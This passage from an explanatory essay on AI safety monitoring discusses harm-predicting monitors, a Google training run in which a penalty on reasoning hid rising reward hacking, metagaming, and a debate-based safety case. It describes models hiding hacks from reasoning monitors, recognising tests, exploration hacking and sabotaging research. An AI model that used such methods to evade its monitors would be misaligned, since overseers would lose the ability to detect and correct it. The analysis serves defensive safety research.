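The evidence is weaker outside direct driving. ReGuard had to keep a shopping cart under $50 by removing at most five items, and succeeded with seven of eight carts. GPT-4o did equally well without special training. With only eight carts, ReGuard's true failure rate could be as high as 47%. In another test, ReGuard advised a simulated driver who was free to ignore it. Failures fell from 55% to 25% with an ordinary driver, but only from 68% to 57% with a driver who ignored all but urgent warnings. This test also gave ReGuard the correct manoeuvre, so the remaining failures happened despite a correct diagnosis.

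Refusal is still the better fallback when doing nothing is safe, as it usually is for an agent that works with files. A recovery policy needs a simulator that predicts consequences accurately, and Pandya and colleagues say that many kinds of agent lack one.

### A penalty that hid the problem

BRT-Align and ReGuard both try to predict harm. Many operators also look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI paper, found that this can work much better than checking actions and outputs alone, and that a weaker model can do the monitoring. Any guarantee based on such a monitor assumes that a model about to misbehave will write about it in its reasoning.

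*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes how Google broke this assumption by accident. The company meant to penalise a model for reward hacking, or taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. But in one training run, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

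If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, 100 hacks at the start would correspond to 126 at the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

The model was hacking more often, and hacks that its reasoning didn't mention had roughly quadrupled. Yet someone counting suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. Even a perfect reader of the reasoning would have missed more than one hack in three, up from one in nine. This is worse than an ordinary silent failure, like the smoke alarm with a dead battery, because the signal that people relied on improved as the protection weakened.

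Google found that mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models. *CoT Monitoring* also found that light training against a reasoning monitor can make a model more capable and better behaved. But an operator who watches only the reasoning cannot tell whether such training has improved the model's behaviour or only the reasoning it writes down.

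Google now cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The general lesson is to keep at least one measurement out of training. Google discovered the rise in hacking because it also examined the solutions. Other operators could examine solutions for a random sample of tasks, or plant tasks with a known shortcut. They could then track the share of hacks that the reasoning fails to mention. When that share passes a stated limit, they should no longer count the reasoning monitor as a safeguard.

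### Monitors of internal activity

Written reasoning may become less informative even if nobody penalises it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model may also be able to control what it writes in its reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any current model, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test did not exist yet.

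Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore focusing on monitors that read a model's internal activity directly, as BRT-Align does. Some of Anthropic's production monitors already use tools that translate this activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defence. Like the approach that failed at Google, these monitors also assume that a model's plans will stay in a form they can recognise. Training a model against such a monitor could teach it to represent the same plan in a different form.

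Tests have a similar problem when a model can tell them apart from real use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated and, in some tests, a better ability to evade monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about oversight or feedback from outside the model's given scenario. Metagaming is harmless by itself, but a model would need it to evade a monitor deliberately.

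Suppose a model passes 300 safety tests, recognises 200 of them as tests, and would behave well in any test it recognised. Only the other 100 are evidence about its behaviour in real use, so the rule of three puts the upper limit on its rate of harm at 3% instead of 1%. To make this correction, testers would have to know which tests the model recognised, and OpenAI warns that metagaming, which includes reasoning about being tested, may not stay visible in the written reasoning. A guarantee about what an agent can do, such as one based on its permissions, avoids this problem because it holds whether or not the model recognises a test.

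### Safeguards that fail together

Since no single monitor is reliable enough, operators use several. If three monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions and do so independently, all three miss only 0.1%. But if they share a flaw that makes all three miss the same 4% of harmful actions, perhaps because they were built from the same base model, the combined miss rate is at least 40 times as high.

The systems in this section contain several such links. In BRT-Align, a mistake by the tweet classifier affects the monitor, the steering and the evaluation. ReGuard's monitor and fallback come from the same learned value function, so an error that makes a dangerous state look safe can delay the alarm and misdirect the recovery. A penalty like Google's would weaken all of the company's monitors that read written reasoning.

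Adding safeguards that rely on different kinds of evidence should help more than adding another monitor of the same kind. One safeguard might monitor the model's internal activity, another might enforce permissions outside the model, and a third might check results afterwards. In tests with planted violations, operators should count the violations that all the safeguards missed instead of multiplying their separate miss rates.

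### Why monitor a system that has a guarantee?

Dalrymple and colleagues want to avoid this dependence on imperfect monitors by proving that an AI system is safe relative to a world model. Their plan for guaranteed safe AI still includes a monitor, which would compare the world model's predictions with what happens in use. If the two disagreed, the system would switch to a safe mode.

One objection is that a system proven safe doesn't need monitoring. If it does need monitoring, then its safety comes from the monitor, and the word "guaranteed" is misleading.

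The proof limits harm if the world model is right, and the monitor checks whether it is right. Suppose the proof limits the yearly risk of a disaster to 0.1%, and there is a 2% chance that the world model is wrong in some way that matters. Without a monitor, the total risk could be as high as 2.1%. If a monitor detects nine in ten of these errors early enough for the system to reach a safe mode, the limit falls to about 0.3%. With a monitor but no proof, there would be no limit on the risk in the other 98% of cases, when the world model is right.

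This answers the objection as stated, but the figure of nine in ten is hard to defend for a capable AI system. A system that searches for the plan with the best predicted result will tend to favour plans that the world model is too optimistic about. The model's errors would then occur mostly where they do the most damage, and a monitor tested on random errors could perform much worse. A monitor of the world model would also miss any harm that the safety specification leaves out.

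The alarm also comes too late if the disaster is the first event that the world model predicts wrongly. In addition, the safe mode needs a safety argument that does not use the world model. Handing control to a simple, separately verified controller might meet this requirement for a power plant, but the equivalent for an AI system that advises a government is less clear.

The objection is therefore more valid for the name than for the plan. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a version of the combined design, and the word "guaranteed" applies only until the monitor raises an alarm.

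### When a few errors are enough

A late alarm matters more when a few errors can do a lot of damage. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction central to a proposed safety argument for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results.

Developers would train it through debate. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, a human judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner. The safety case makes four claims:

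1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible strategies.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate below a limit, ε.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The third claim allows for distribution shift. The developers keep judging the agent's work by debate and retrain the agent at regular intervals, which brings the error rate back down if it starts to rise. If one error does at most ρ harm and the developers retrain every *k* decisions, a sudden shift can do at most ρ*k* harm before they correct it. Buhl and colleagues call a setting low-stakes if ρ*k* is small compared with everything at stake.

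Suppose that the file agent's developers retrain it every 200 tasks, and that restoring a wrongly deleted file from a backup takes an hour. If the error rate rises from 5% to 14% when the office reorganises its folders, the shift adds about 18 hours of restoration work before the next retraining. Even if every task went wrong, the total would be 200 hours. Without backups, a single task could destroy an irreplaceable file.

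With perfect feedback, the total loss over T decisions grows no faster than ρ*k*√T, so the average loss per decision shrinks over time. Debate leaves some error rate ε′ even after training, which adds a loss of up to ρε′T. The guarantee degrades gracefully because the bound on this added loss is proportional to ε′.

The fourth claim can still fail abruptly. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and needs at least 30 bad ones to sabotage a project. If errors are independent, the chance that a run contains enough of them is:

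| Error rate | 30 bad actions needed | 1 bad action needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | Practically zero | 5% |
| 1% | Less than one in a million | Almost certain |
| 2% | About 2% | Almost certain |
| 3% | More than half | Almost certain |

An average error rate of 1% is safe in the middle column only because the errors are spread out. An agent that deliberately took 30 bad actions in every third run, and none in the others, would have the same average and could sabotage a third of its projects. The developers therefore need to limit errors within each run as well as on average. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every error is as harmful as possible, and they try to keep the agent from coordinating its errors across runs by resetting its data centre each time.

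For low-stakes work, a guarantee that degrades gracefully is the better design. Stopping at every sign of drift would waste useful work, and the developers can measure the error rate, retrain and continue. They still need an alarm that goes off before the protection is gone. In this example that happens at an error rate of 3%, so the alarm might be set at 1.5%. The rate must also come from checked results rather than from the agent's own reasoning, or a change like the one at Google could make the agent appear to improve while its work gets worse.

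A guarantee cannot degrade gracefully in the high-stakes settings of the right-hand column, where a single error can cause the harm. An agent with a 1% error rate that takes 1,000 actions before its next retraining will almost certainly make one. Buhl and colleagues accept that their third and fourth claims fail in these settings. They suggest judging proposed actions and training on them before any takes effect, but expect this to solve only part of the problem. A guarantee for such a setting should fail loudly, before the agent acts. This is feasible for assumptions that software can check directly, such as whether the sandbox is on or which permissions the agent holds, but much less feasible for an assumption about the agent's honesty.

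The first claim shows how hard honesty is to check. A model might engage in exploration hacking, which means avoiding certain strategies in training so that training never reinforces them. Its scores would level off as if it had learned to play as well as possible, so the failure would be silent. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule this out, and that current techniques do not make their safety case strong.

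Designers can often turn a high-stakes setting into a low-stakes one. In the sketch, the research agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours. It then sends out a single paper, which the developers use only if it passes several further debates. For a file agent, backups and a delay before permanent deletion would have a similar effect. An operator should either deny the agent permission to take irreversible actions or require a person to approve each one, with few enough requests that the person has time to read them.
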